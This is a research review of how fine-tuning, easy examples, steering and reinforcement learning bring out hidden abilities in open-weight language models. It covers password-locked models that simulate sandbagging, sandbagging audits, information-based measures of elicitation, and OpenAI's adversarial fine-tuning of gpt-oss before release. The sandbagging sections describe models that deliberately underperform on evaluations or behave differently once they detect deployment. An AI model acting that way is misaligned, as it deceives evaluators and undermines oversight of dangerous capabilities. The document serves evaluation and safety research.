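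Pikus and colleagues provide evidence that a model learns little from problems it can already solve, but not that it needs examples that are hard for people, because their "hard" examples were still school maths problems. Their evidence for transfer to much harder problems is weak. On a 15-question competition exam, training on the hardest tenth of examples raised the Qwen3 model's score from 33.3% to 40.0%, a gain of one correct answer.

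### Results from 2026

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the February 2026 planning study by Fangru Lin and colleagues, suggests that the content of the training answers matters. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which used answers without reasoning, was the only method that did not help with larger problems. The two other forms of fine-tuning, which used answers with worked reasoning, did help, and reinforcement learning helped most. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

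This may help explain the 2025 grids, since the answers in some of those datasets are a single letter or word. GSM8k, which includes worked solutions, was one of the datasets where the Qwen models did transfer. The Llama models did not transfer on it, so worked solutions alone are not enough.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, provide a cleaner test of the training method. They generated new arithmetic and logic puzzles, which made it unlikely that the models had seen them before, and defined difficulty by the structure of the problem. In one experiment they used reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with one to five steps. These are the scores on problems with eleven or more:

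| Model | Before training | After training on 1–5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69% | 75% |

These are gains over the untrained model, on problems at least twice as long as any in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning did worse, and on two of the three kinds of puzzle it sometimes left models below their starting scores on the harder problems. Mordig and colleagues did not use model failures to define difficulty, so the losses in the 2025 study probably don't come from item response theory alone. They also found that ordering the examples from easy to hard made no consistent difference.

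*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also used supervised fine-tuning, found similar drops in performance. Easy training data improved results on easy tests but worsened them on harder ones. A small amount of very hard data worsened all results. As the amount of data grew, harder examples began to improve results on hard tests, while easy data still added little. Most bins in the 2025 study held only about a hundred examples, so its results for hard training data might have been better with more examples.

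*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance in other subjects can fall early in supervised fine-tuning and recover later, so an experiment that ends too soon may show a failure that further training would have removed. Stronger models also transferred more of what they learned to other subjects than weaker ones, which tended to copy the length of the worked answers but not the method. In that study, training on long worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game was enough to improve results in several unrelated areas.

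Several studies of other training methods find easy data useful, within limits:

- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of 3.5% to 12.1% in maths from reinforcement learning that began with a small set of easy labelled problems, as well as gains in science.
- *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models could learn to solve hard problems from a mixture of simpler ones, but failed when they trained only on very simple ones.
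- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared primary-school maths with very advanced maths in a method where a teacher model corrects a student model's own attempts. The final scores differed by less than two points, and a broad mixture of difficulties generally beat both.

Results outside maths and puzzles are scarcer. In *MetaLint*, Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025) trained models to find breaches of programming guidelines that automatic tools can detect, then tested them on guidelines that require judgement. A 4-billion-parameter model's detection score, which penalises both missed breaches and false alarms, rose from 25.9% to 70.4%. However, about half of the test files contained a breach, so a model that flagged every file would score roughly 68%, only slightly below the trained model's score. When the trained model had to identify the offending lines, it scored 26.7%.

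Nobody appears to have repeated the item response experiment on the leading open-weight models of 2026. The largest model that Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned had 14 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as gpt-oss-120b. They expect their findings to hold at other sizes because the pattern was similar from 1 billion parameters upwards. But evidence that stronger models transfer more from worked reasoning gives some reason to doubt that they will.

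## Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden on purpose

The experiments so far show how much training raised a model's score, but not how much higher it could have gone. If an ordinary model scores 40% on a test before training and 55% afterwards, its full ability might be 56% or 90%, and nobody knows which. A developer who trains a model to check it for hidden dangerous abilities has the same problem, because finding none could mean either that the model has none or that the developer used the wrong training.

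Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding the abilities they would try to recover. A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular phrase. The researchers know the phrase, so they can measure what the model can do, then test how much of that performance they can recover without it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a short talk on the paper, co-author Krasheninnikov (2024) explains that the ability is definitely there, "so we know what to aim for".

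### How the lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues trained open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when given a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The weaker model had been trained on the task, so its answers were real attempts, though mostly bad ones. After this training, the maths model solved about 3% of problems without the password and about 46% with it.

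The researchers were mainly worried about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Their results may apply less well to a model whose abilities are hidden by accident.

The password score also represents the most that a prompt could get out of the model. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. The researchers point out that further fine-tuning or tools might raise the score, and anyone with an open-weight model can use both.

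They used four harmless tasks, with separate problems for locking the models, recovering the abilities and running the final test.

| Task | Problems | Source of the good demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | A handful |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | GPT-4 | A handful |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | GPT-4's explanations of errors it had inserted | A handful, but the score stayed well below the ceiling |
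| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 15,439 | The answer key | A few hundred |

### A few good answers go a long way

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. In maths, eight were enough. On these tasks, 512 demonstrations did not work much better than four.

Multiple-choice questions needed far more examples. A worked solution to a maths problem shows the model hundreds of words of competent reasoning, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter. Krasheninnikov says that each multiple-choice example provides only about one token of information (a token is the small unit of text that a model reads and writes). A single letter is also easier to memorise. This fits the previous section's evidence that worked solutions transfer better than bare answers, although the models in that section were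 learning to solve harder problems, whereas these models already had the ability.

In the final version of the paper, Greenblatt and colleagues report that putting up to ten solved maths problems in the prompt did not change the locked model's score, and neither did some simple attempts to trick it. Only prompts that contained something very close to the password helped. The researchers had not tried hard to make the lock resist prompting, and they warn against using these models to judge prompting methods. Still, a developer who tested this model only with prompts would miss an ability that a few rounds of fine-tuning would reveal.

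### Training on one level or one subject

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether demonstrations from one part of a task would restore the model's ability on the rest. They divided the maths problems into four groups by the collection's official difficulty levels, trained the locked model on 512 solutions from one group, and averaged its scores over all four. The model solved about 4% of the problems before this training and about half afterwards, whichever group it had trained on. This was roughly the same as its score after training on a mixture.

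This looks like very strong easy-to-hard generalization. However, the average includes the group the model trained on, and a one-point shortfall in the average could be a four-point shortfall on the hardest group. The paper reports scores on the untrained groups alone for subjects, but not for difficulty levels. Still, performance on the hard problems must have mostly recovered for the average to come so close.

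Training on one subject also unlocked others. Training on algebra unlocked geometry, and a model with both its code and maths abilities locked recovered both after training on either one. Results on the multiple-choice exams varied more with the subject. In another version, each subject or difficulty level had its own password, and training on one still unlocked the others. This version is a weak test for difficulty levels because the separate passwords didn't hide much. The model solved 31% of the maths problems without any password.

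These results conflict with the 2025 item response study, in which gains shrank as the difficulty of the test questions moved further from that of the training questions. The most likely reason is that the researchers had trained a single behavior into the locked model, which was to answer like a weak model on both easy and hard problems unless the password appeared. Any training that removes this behavior on easy problems will probably remove it on hard ones too. An ordinary model that fails on hard problems may have no such behavior to remove.

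*Password-locked models*, a blog post by Fabien Roger that introduced the idea, describes an earlier experiment in which the lock covered only the hard problems. Four small models learned to add single-digit numbers. They always added two to six numbers correctly, but added seven to ten correctly only with the password. Roger fine-tuned them on correct answers to the easy sums and then used reinforcement learning on all the sums, without the password. Accuracy on the hard sums barely rose in any of the four.

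The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, two of them lost some of their earlier ability during the training, and Roger thought that more time and skill might have unlocked the models. But this experiment is closer to the question about hazardous fields than the larger experiment is in one respect, because a capable open-weight model already answers most easy questions correctly, as these small models did. Training it on more easy answers may therefore change it little.

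In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in much larger models. Their team, led by the UK AI Security Institute, locked two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy imitated a weaker model on almost everything, while the other did so only on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice problems in computer security. A second group, who did not know which models had locks, then looked for the hidden abilities.

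Training the broadly locked model on a single demonstration from one task improved its scores on others. One graduate-level science answer raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points. Training the narrowly locked model on a demonstration from a set of reasoning puzzles raised its score on similar puzzles by 7 points but did not improve its score on the security exercises. A demonstration from the security exercises raised that score by about 35 points. A tester who doesn't know how a model came to underperform therefore can't tell in advance whether training it on one task will improve its scores on others.

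Greenblatt and colleagues report a related limit. They left one subject out when they locked a model, then trained the model on good answers in that subject to see whether this would be an easy way to unlock it. They say it was "not very effective" because the lock had spread to the omitted subject. The evidence is less clear than the summary suggests, since a chart in the appendix shows that the omitted subject needed about as many demonstrations as the others.

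### Poor answers and answers that don't fit

The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good solutions with ones written by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B itself but usually stayed well below their ceiling. Adding more of these solutions did not close the gap, because a model trained on mediocre answers partly learns to imitate them.

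Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was capable of better work than the earlier model, the test may have measured something closer to the earlier model's level. They say this weakens any conclusion drawn from the test.

Correct answers weren't always enough either. In the code critique task, the demonstrations were GPT-4's explanations of mistakes it had put into the code, so they were generally right. Training on them never brought the locked model up to its password score, but training on demonstrations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate did. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model could not reproduce the GPT-4 explanations well. The quality of a demonstration here therefore depends on whether the model can produce something like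 it, as well as on whether the answer is correct. Difficulty reproducing demonstrations may also help explain the trouble Kordi and colleagues had with the solutions supplied with MATH.

Even fine-tuning on a small number of the weak model's bad answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues could not fully explain this effect, which was far smaller than the one from good demonstrations. It suggests that almost any disturbance can weaken this kind of lock a little, which is a reason to be cautious about small gains.

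Reinforcement learning can sometimes replace good demonstrations when none are available, provided that someone can tell good answers from bad. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden ability in code writing and code critique. But the model has to give some good answers to begin with. Recovery was worse for the locked maths model, which imitated a model so bad at maths that it rarely gave a good answer.

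In 2026, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied cases where the people or models giving feedback are weaker than the model being trained. It reports that combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably recovered the model's abilities in maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the underperforming model was a version of gpt-oss-120b, and the supervisors included the far smaller Llama 3.1-8B. So the ceiling that poor demonstrations impose applies only to imitation and may not hold under other kinds of training. MATS, the research fellowship that hosted the work, adds that the method works only if the model cannot distinguish training from deployment. Otherwise the model can do well during training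 and underperform again afterwards.

These experiments suggest that the quality of examples may matter more than their difficulty. In maths, changing the difficulty of the examples barely affected recovery, while replacing GPT-4's solutions with Llama-7B's had a large effect. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not test good answers to easy problems against poor answers to hard ones, and their lock made difficulty matter less than it otherwise might.

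Hard examples also tend to contain more mistakes in practice, so easy examples might attract a low-resource adversary mainly because they are the most likely to be correct. But the good demonstrations in the maths experiment were full solutions from what was then one of the best models, and a few correct but terse answers might not have worked as well. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training*, a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt write that it may be very hard to create demonstrations that are good enough and close enough to how the model itself would do the task.

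### Firmer locks

Light fine-tuning locked these models, which may explain why light fine-tuning could also unlock them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a toy problem in which models of only 18 million parameters applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task properly and were locked later, while others were trained with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent. The total was still small, but the cost has kept anyone from repeating the comparison with models of a realistic size.

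In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit-breaking to build a stronger lock for larger models. When the password is missing, circuit-breaking changes the model's internal representations as well as what it writes, whereas an ordinary lock changes only what it writes. The method assumes that this makes the ability harder to recover (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues then compared three ways of recovering the ability: prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters.

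| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Writing code, with the firmer lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Recovered the ability with both kinds of lock | Failed |
| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | The method they recommend where possible | Recovered the ability |

How well prompting works depends heavily on the task. A developer who tried it only on multiple-choice questions would conclude that it works, even against the firmer lock, and would miss the hidden ability to write code. This matters because many proxy benchmarks are multiple-choice. Prompting had failed in the 2024 experiments, but the multiple-choice model there had specifically learned to ignore a correct example in its prompt. Hofstätter and colleagues found some signs that combining methods works better than one alone, but they conclude that evaluators should fine-tune if they can.

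Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) overturned the verdict on steering about a year later, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They used a different form of steering on eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, they recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. On circuit-broken models, their method could not even restore coherent text.

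Le and colleagues found that an adjustment worked out from school science questions also restored the locked models' scores on WMDP, a proxy benchmark of multiple-choice questions related to biological and computer security hazards. School science can't have taught the models that material, so the adjustment clearly elicited knowledge they already had. However, the researchers had hidden that knowledge themselves, and the adjustment depended on how they had hidden it, not on the subject. It did not carry over to models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt. The result is therefore good evidence that one lock can cover both school science and hazardous topics, but it provides little evidence about models that nobody has locked.

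### Abilities that nobody hid

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their locked models are artificial. During locking, each model had seen many excellent answers, always alongside the password. It had therefore already learned to give such answers, and fine-tuning only had to make it do so without the password. An ordinary model might know the relevant facts without ever having combined them into a good answer. The researchers expect that such a model could need many more demonstrations, and say that their results are less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate sandbagging.

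Natural cases could also be easier. Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, and the locked models of 2024 were small. A model that nobody has locked also hasn't been trained to give bad answers. It is unclear which of these considerations matters most, and experiments on locked models can't settle the question.

Taylor and colleagues provide a little evidence from models without locks. Some of the honest models they included for comparison also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a single demonstration. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles, whether the demonstration was a puzzle or a programming problem. The researchers kept whichever version of each trained model scored best on the test, which probably exaggerates the gains. Even so, one programming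 problem can't have given the model new knowledge about puzzles, so it seems the model already had an ability that the first test missed.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the locked models to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not appear and most scores went down. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, though often with training material much closer to the test. A model that never refuses may therefore still score far below its best.

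Training could also raise the locked models' scores above their password scores, which were supposed to be the ceiling. The broadly locked model always did better after training on a demonstration than with its password. The narrowly locked one gained about 35 points on the security exercises, while its password added only 13. Some of the extra gain may have come from how the researchers chose which version to report, and some from new skill or a better approach to the exercises. The honest models have no password score, so nobody can tell whether 10 points was most of what the first test had missed or only a small part.

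## Measuring whether training surfaces an ability or teaches it

Ordinary models have no password score to compare with, so researchers need another sign that training has brought out an existing ability. One candidate is how much information a model needs from its training examples to do well.

The amount of information matters because someone has to supply it. Suppose two open-weight models both score 30% on a test in a specialist subject. One learned the subject during pre-training but doesn't apply it to questions in this form, while the other never learned it. A handful of examples might bring the first model to 80%, but the second might need thousands, written by people who know the subject. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the barrier to teaching an absent ability as higher and more predictable than the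 barrier to surfacing an existing one.

A developer can't tell from the 30% score which kind of model they have. A model that Greenblatt and colleagues locked with a password could score the same as one whose developer had filtered the subject out of its pre-training data. A higher score after training doesn't distinguish them either, because both can improve with enough data.

### Counting loss in bits

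A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on a question depends on the probability it gave to the correct one:

loss = −log₂ P(correct answer)

Loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 100% has a loss of zero, 50% means 1 bit, 25% means 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit. Loss is more informative than a test mark because it also shows how close a wrong answer was. For instance, the four high-school examples got the largest Llama-2 model full credit on a computer science question, but reduced its loss only from about 2.2 bits to 1.9.

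Bits also measure the length of a message, and Donoway and colleagues use this to explain their method. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, which she sends to Bob one at a time. They use the model's predictions as a code, so an answer takes fewer bits to send when the model assigns it a higher probability. After each answer, they both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. If the model learns something useful, the next answer takes fewer bits. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any of its parameters.

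The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that example. Some of this information is of no use for new questions. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract the trained model's average loss on new test questions from each term:

EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss before training on that example − final test loss)

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much information a model learned from its training examples that also helps it predict other answers. A developer can calculate it from ordinary training records and a set of test questions.

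### Two invented training runs

Two hypothetical models answer questions with four options. At first, both give the correct option a probability of 25%, a loss of 2 bits. After training on 1,000 examples, both give it about 93%, a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches this level after a single example, while the second improves evenly over all 1,000.

| Training example | First model's loss beforehand | Second model's loss beforehand |
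| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 2nd | 0.1 | just under 2.0 |
| 500th | 0.1 | about 1.05 |
| 1,000th | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Excess description length | 1.9 bits | about 950 bits |

The first model's loss is above its final level only on the first example, by 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 bits. The second model's loss is on average 0.95 bits above its final level, which comes to about 950 bits over 1,000 examples. Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models, but the second absorbed about 500 times as much information.

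A low total does not by itself show elicitation, because the model may have learned almost nothing. If the second run had stopped after 100 examples, the total would have been just under 10 bits, but the loss would have fallen only to about 1.8 bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare the total with the improvement it produced, and track how the average per example changes as the data grows. In the first run, this average falls from 0.019 bits with 100 examples to 0.0019 with 1,000. In the second, it rises from about 0.1 to 0.95. They treat a falling average as the sign of elicitation and an average that rises at first as the sign of teaching.

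The average can rise during teaching because a subject has many parts. Suppose it consists of 100 separate concepts and each example covers one at random. After ten examples, a model still can't answer most test questions. As it meets more of the concepts, its test loss falls, and the information from earlier examples becomes more useful. In Donoway and colleagues' idealised version, the average peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, or 179 examples here, then falls because new examples mostly repeat known concepts. A researcher who tried only large datasets might therefore see a falling average and mistake teaching for elicitation.

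Donoway and colleagues also explain why one example can be enough. A model might see several reasonable ways to respond to "What is 2 + 2?", such as "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of response the questioner wants, and the model can already give it. Choosing among eight equally likely kinds of response would take 3 bits of information.

They also mistakenly claim that a yes-or-no answer, which has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, can on average provide more than 1 bit about which rule is correct. One surprising "yes" can provide 3 bits, but the average over both answers cannot exceed 1. The mistake doesn't affect the formula for excess description length.

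### What can distort the measure

The measure depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. If poor training settings make a model learn slowly, its loss stays high for longer and the total is larger, so a latent ability could look like an absent one. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to show that teaching an ability would take a lot of information, because a more skilful adversary might need far less.

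Learning the answer format can also distort the result. A model might quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" and only later learn to answer correctly, which makes the average fall briefly before it rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. This precaution seems to matter, since trivial questions produced much of the gain on college exams in the 2024 study.

One check is to give the training questions random answers. A model can memorise these answers, but doing so doesn't help it with new questions, so the excess description length should be close to zero however long the training lasts. Donoway and colleagues report that it was. It can be negative if training makes a model worse at predicting new answers.

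### A few bits from one example

*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applied the measure to models from several families and of several sizes. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

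The best evidence that the measure detects prior knowledge comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues preview in their theoretical paper. They taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before training them on the target task. This reduced the information needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the average from rising to falling. Because the researchers controlled what the models knew beforehand, the change is hard to explain as an accident of the task. The paper lists Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters for these experiments, so the experiments also leave out the largest open-weight models.

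An example from a specialist field can take an expert hours to write, even if the model learns only 2 bits from it. But an adversary who needs one such example has a much easier task than one who needs a thousand.

### How small a change can be

Another way to study elicitation is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its parameters trained, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

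If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold the contents of a specialist subject, so most of the knowledge behind the recovered performance must have been in the model already. A better choice of parameters might recover the same performance with even fewer. However, "up to half" describes the best cases and, as with the supervision gap recovered, a large share of a small difference is still a small gain.

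*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with a method that adjusts a whole model through a few shared numbers. It used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, and needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

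Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward contains little besides the information the model needs. If the model makes four attempts at a problem and each is marked only right or wrong, it receives at most 4 bits. A written solution also contains wording and other details that the model is trained to reproduce, whether or not they matter. They propose that such small changes succeed because the model already had the knowledge and needed only a different style, perhaps one with longer written reasoning.

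Some of the 15-point gain may come from the test conditions. Another table in the paper, with baseline scores from another team, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score there to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The model's average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

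Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. If that trend continues, the largest open-weight models may be the easiest to adapt. However, all these results are for maths.

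A small change to a model may still require a lot of data. Morris and colleagues found their 13 numbers by training on the full set of 7,500 problems three times, so we can't infer from the small parameter count how few problems would have been enough.

### The shortest set of instructions

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much information someone has to add to a given model to bring it to a given score. They look for the shortest computer program that does this and measure its length in bits. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or new parameter values, so one measure covers all three.

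The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%. One of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do much better. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. A short program can therefore bring out an ability up to one level, but improving it further can take a far longer one, so the distinction between elicitation and teaching is partly a matter of degree.

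The shortest programs were mostly prompts, longer ones used training examples, and the longest stored new parameters. Instruction-tuned models needed much shorter programs than base models. Their scores hardly changed once a program exceeded 10,000 bits, because the developer's training had already produced most of the improvement. But that training included GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the difference between instruction-tuned and base models.

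Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their framework could help with decisions about releasing open weights. For a dangerous task, a developer would compare the length of the shortest program that succeeds without the model to the length of the shortest one that succeeds with it. If the difference were small, releasing the model would make the task hardly any easier. Nobody can calculate the first length, and experiments give only an upper limit on the second. Finding a short program that uses the model therefore proves that the ability is easy to bring out, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is hard. The comparison also uses having no model as its baseline, while marginal risk depends on what existing models already provide.

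### Why a low total does not show transfer to hard problems

The argument about low-resource adversaries depends on easy examples bringing out performance on hard problems. Excess description length does not test this, because its definition uses test questions from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same mix of topics and difficulty. If a model trains on easy chemistry questions, its final test loss is measured on other easy chemistry questions. A total of 2 bits would suggest that the model already knew easy chemistry, but it would not show whether the model had improved at hard chemistry or knew any hard chemistry at all.

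To find out whether an ability transfers, researchers have to measure performance on hard questions before and after easy training, as the studies of school and college questions did. Using harder test questions in the formula doesn't measure this. Suppose the model's loss is 0.3 bits on each easy training example and its final loss on hard questions is 1.5 bits. Each example then contributes 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 bits, so the total is negative even if training halved the loss on hard questions from 3 bits to 1.5.

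A mixed test set doesn't fully solve the problem either. Donoway and colleagues consider a case where the data fall into separate groups and learning a rule helps with only one of them. If 5% of the questions are hard and training reduces the loss on those by 2 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.1 bits. A large gain on a few dangerous questions could therefore barely change the average. Their example also assumes that training on one group doesn't help with the others, and easy-to-hard generalization would violate that assumption.

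The experiments therefore support the part of the argument about latent knowledge, but they don't show that easy examples are suitable for bringing that knowledge out.

### Making rare answers common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviors it can practically reach. They call training elicitation if it makes some of these behaviors more likely, and creation, or teaching, if it adds new ones. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments of their own.

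They borrow their mathematics from the physics of free energy. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. The ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn nothing, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the model originally gave a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, it now does so about 96% of the time. If it gave one once in a trillion attempts, it still does so only about once in 45 million.

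A model can therefore go from almost total failure to almost total success without gaining any new ability in this sense. One way to detect such cases is to let the original model make many attempts and check whether any are correct. Li and Liu conclude that a better score alone doesn't show that training created an ability.

Li and Liu argue that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each surface existing abilities or teach new ones, although people often describe the first as imitation and the second as discovery. Supervised fine-tuning may only make existing behavior more reliable, but it can also teach new behavior if the examples come from a stronger model, a search through many solutions, or work done with tools. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model mostly makes that model's rare successes more common, but it can extend what the model can do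 when combined with search, tools, or feedback from an environment.

Some tasks require a long series of steps that the model is unlikely to produce. Repeated sampling may never yield a complete success, which leaves nothing to reward. Li and Liu think that progress on such tasks requires changing how the model produces its attempts, for example by keeping promising partial solutions or rewarding useful intermediate steps. If the model lacks the necessary information altogether, someone has to add it.

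Li and Liu define accessible support relative to a budget for sampling and training, so a behavior that is inaccessible with ten attempts may be accessible with ten thousand. Many attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. For a hazard evaluation, the relevant budget is the adversary's, including their ability to judge the answers, and this budget may differ considerably from the developer's.

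## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed a strong adversary when it tested gpt-oss before releasing the weights on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models and with human experts. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

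Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, how much more capability someone could draw from it with stronger methods, and how easily they could do so.

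OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, defines a "High" level of ability. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. In cybersecurity, according to TechInformed, a High model could either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did no fine-tuning in this area because they thought gpt-oss was far from High and doubted that a little more training would change that.

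The researchers did not try to determine whether gpt-oss was High, because OpenAI bases that decision on more than test scores. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

### A well-funded adversary

Wallace and colleagues considered an adversary who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data in the hazardous field, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computation. This adversary cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on one.

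OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, that would come to about $4 million, although developing a model costs much more than its final training run. The assumed adversary, with a seven-figure budget, might therefore spend about as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on that run.

OpenAI's test simulated an adversary with money, specialist skill and expert data, all of which a low-resource adversary lacks. The company's own staff did the training, using its best internal methods and some data that experts had helped to build. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of this data.

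Assuming a strong adversary makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, because if a skilled team with expert data can't make it dangerous, an amateur with school-level questions probably can't either. But if the skilled team succeeds, the developer doesn't know which of the team's advantages mattered. Success might have required a million dollars and expert data, or a thousand dollars and easy examples might have been enough. OpenAI didn't face this problem because it judged that gpt-oss had stayed below High.

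How well we can infer the risk from weak adversaries by testing a strong one also depends on how well the strong one did. Wallace and colleagues say their result helps estimate an "upper bound" on the risk from novices, but they list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pre-training to restore biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. In the model card, OpenAI more accurately describes its cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds on what the model can do.

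The term "low-resource actors" in OpenAI's model card can mislead, because it doesn't seem to mean hobbyists with one graphics card. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and asked the company to clarify what it assumed about low-resource actors. METR counts the description of the adversary with a seven-figure budget as the answer.

### Biology scores against experts

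Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High capability threshold. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

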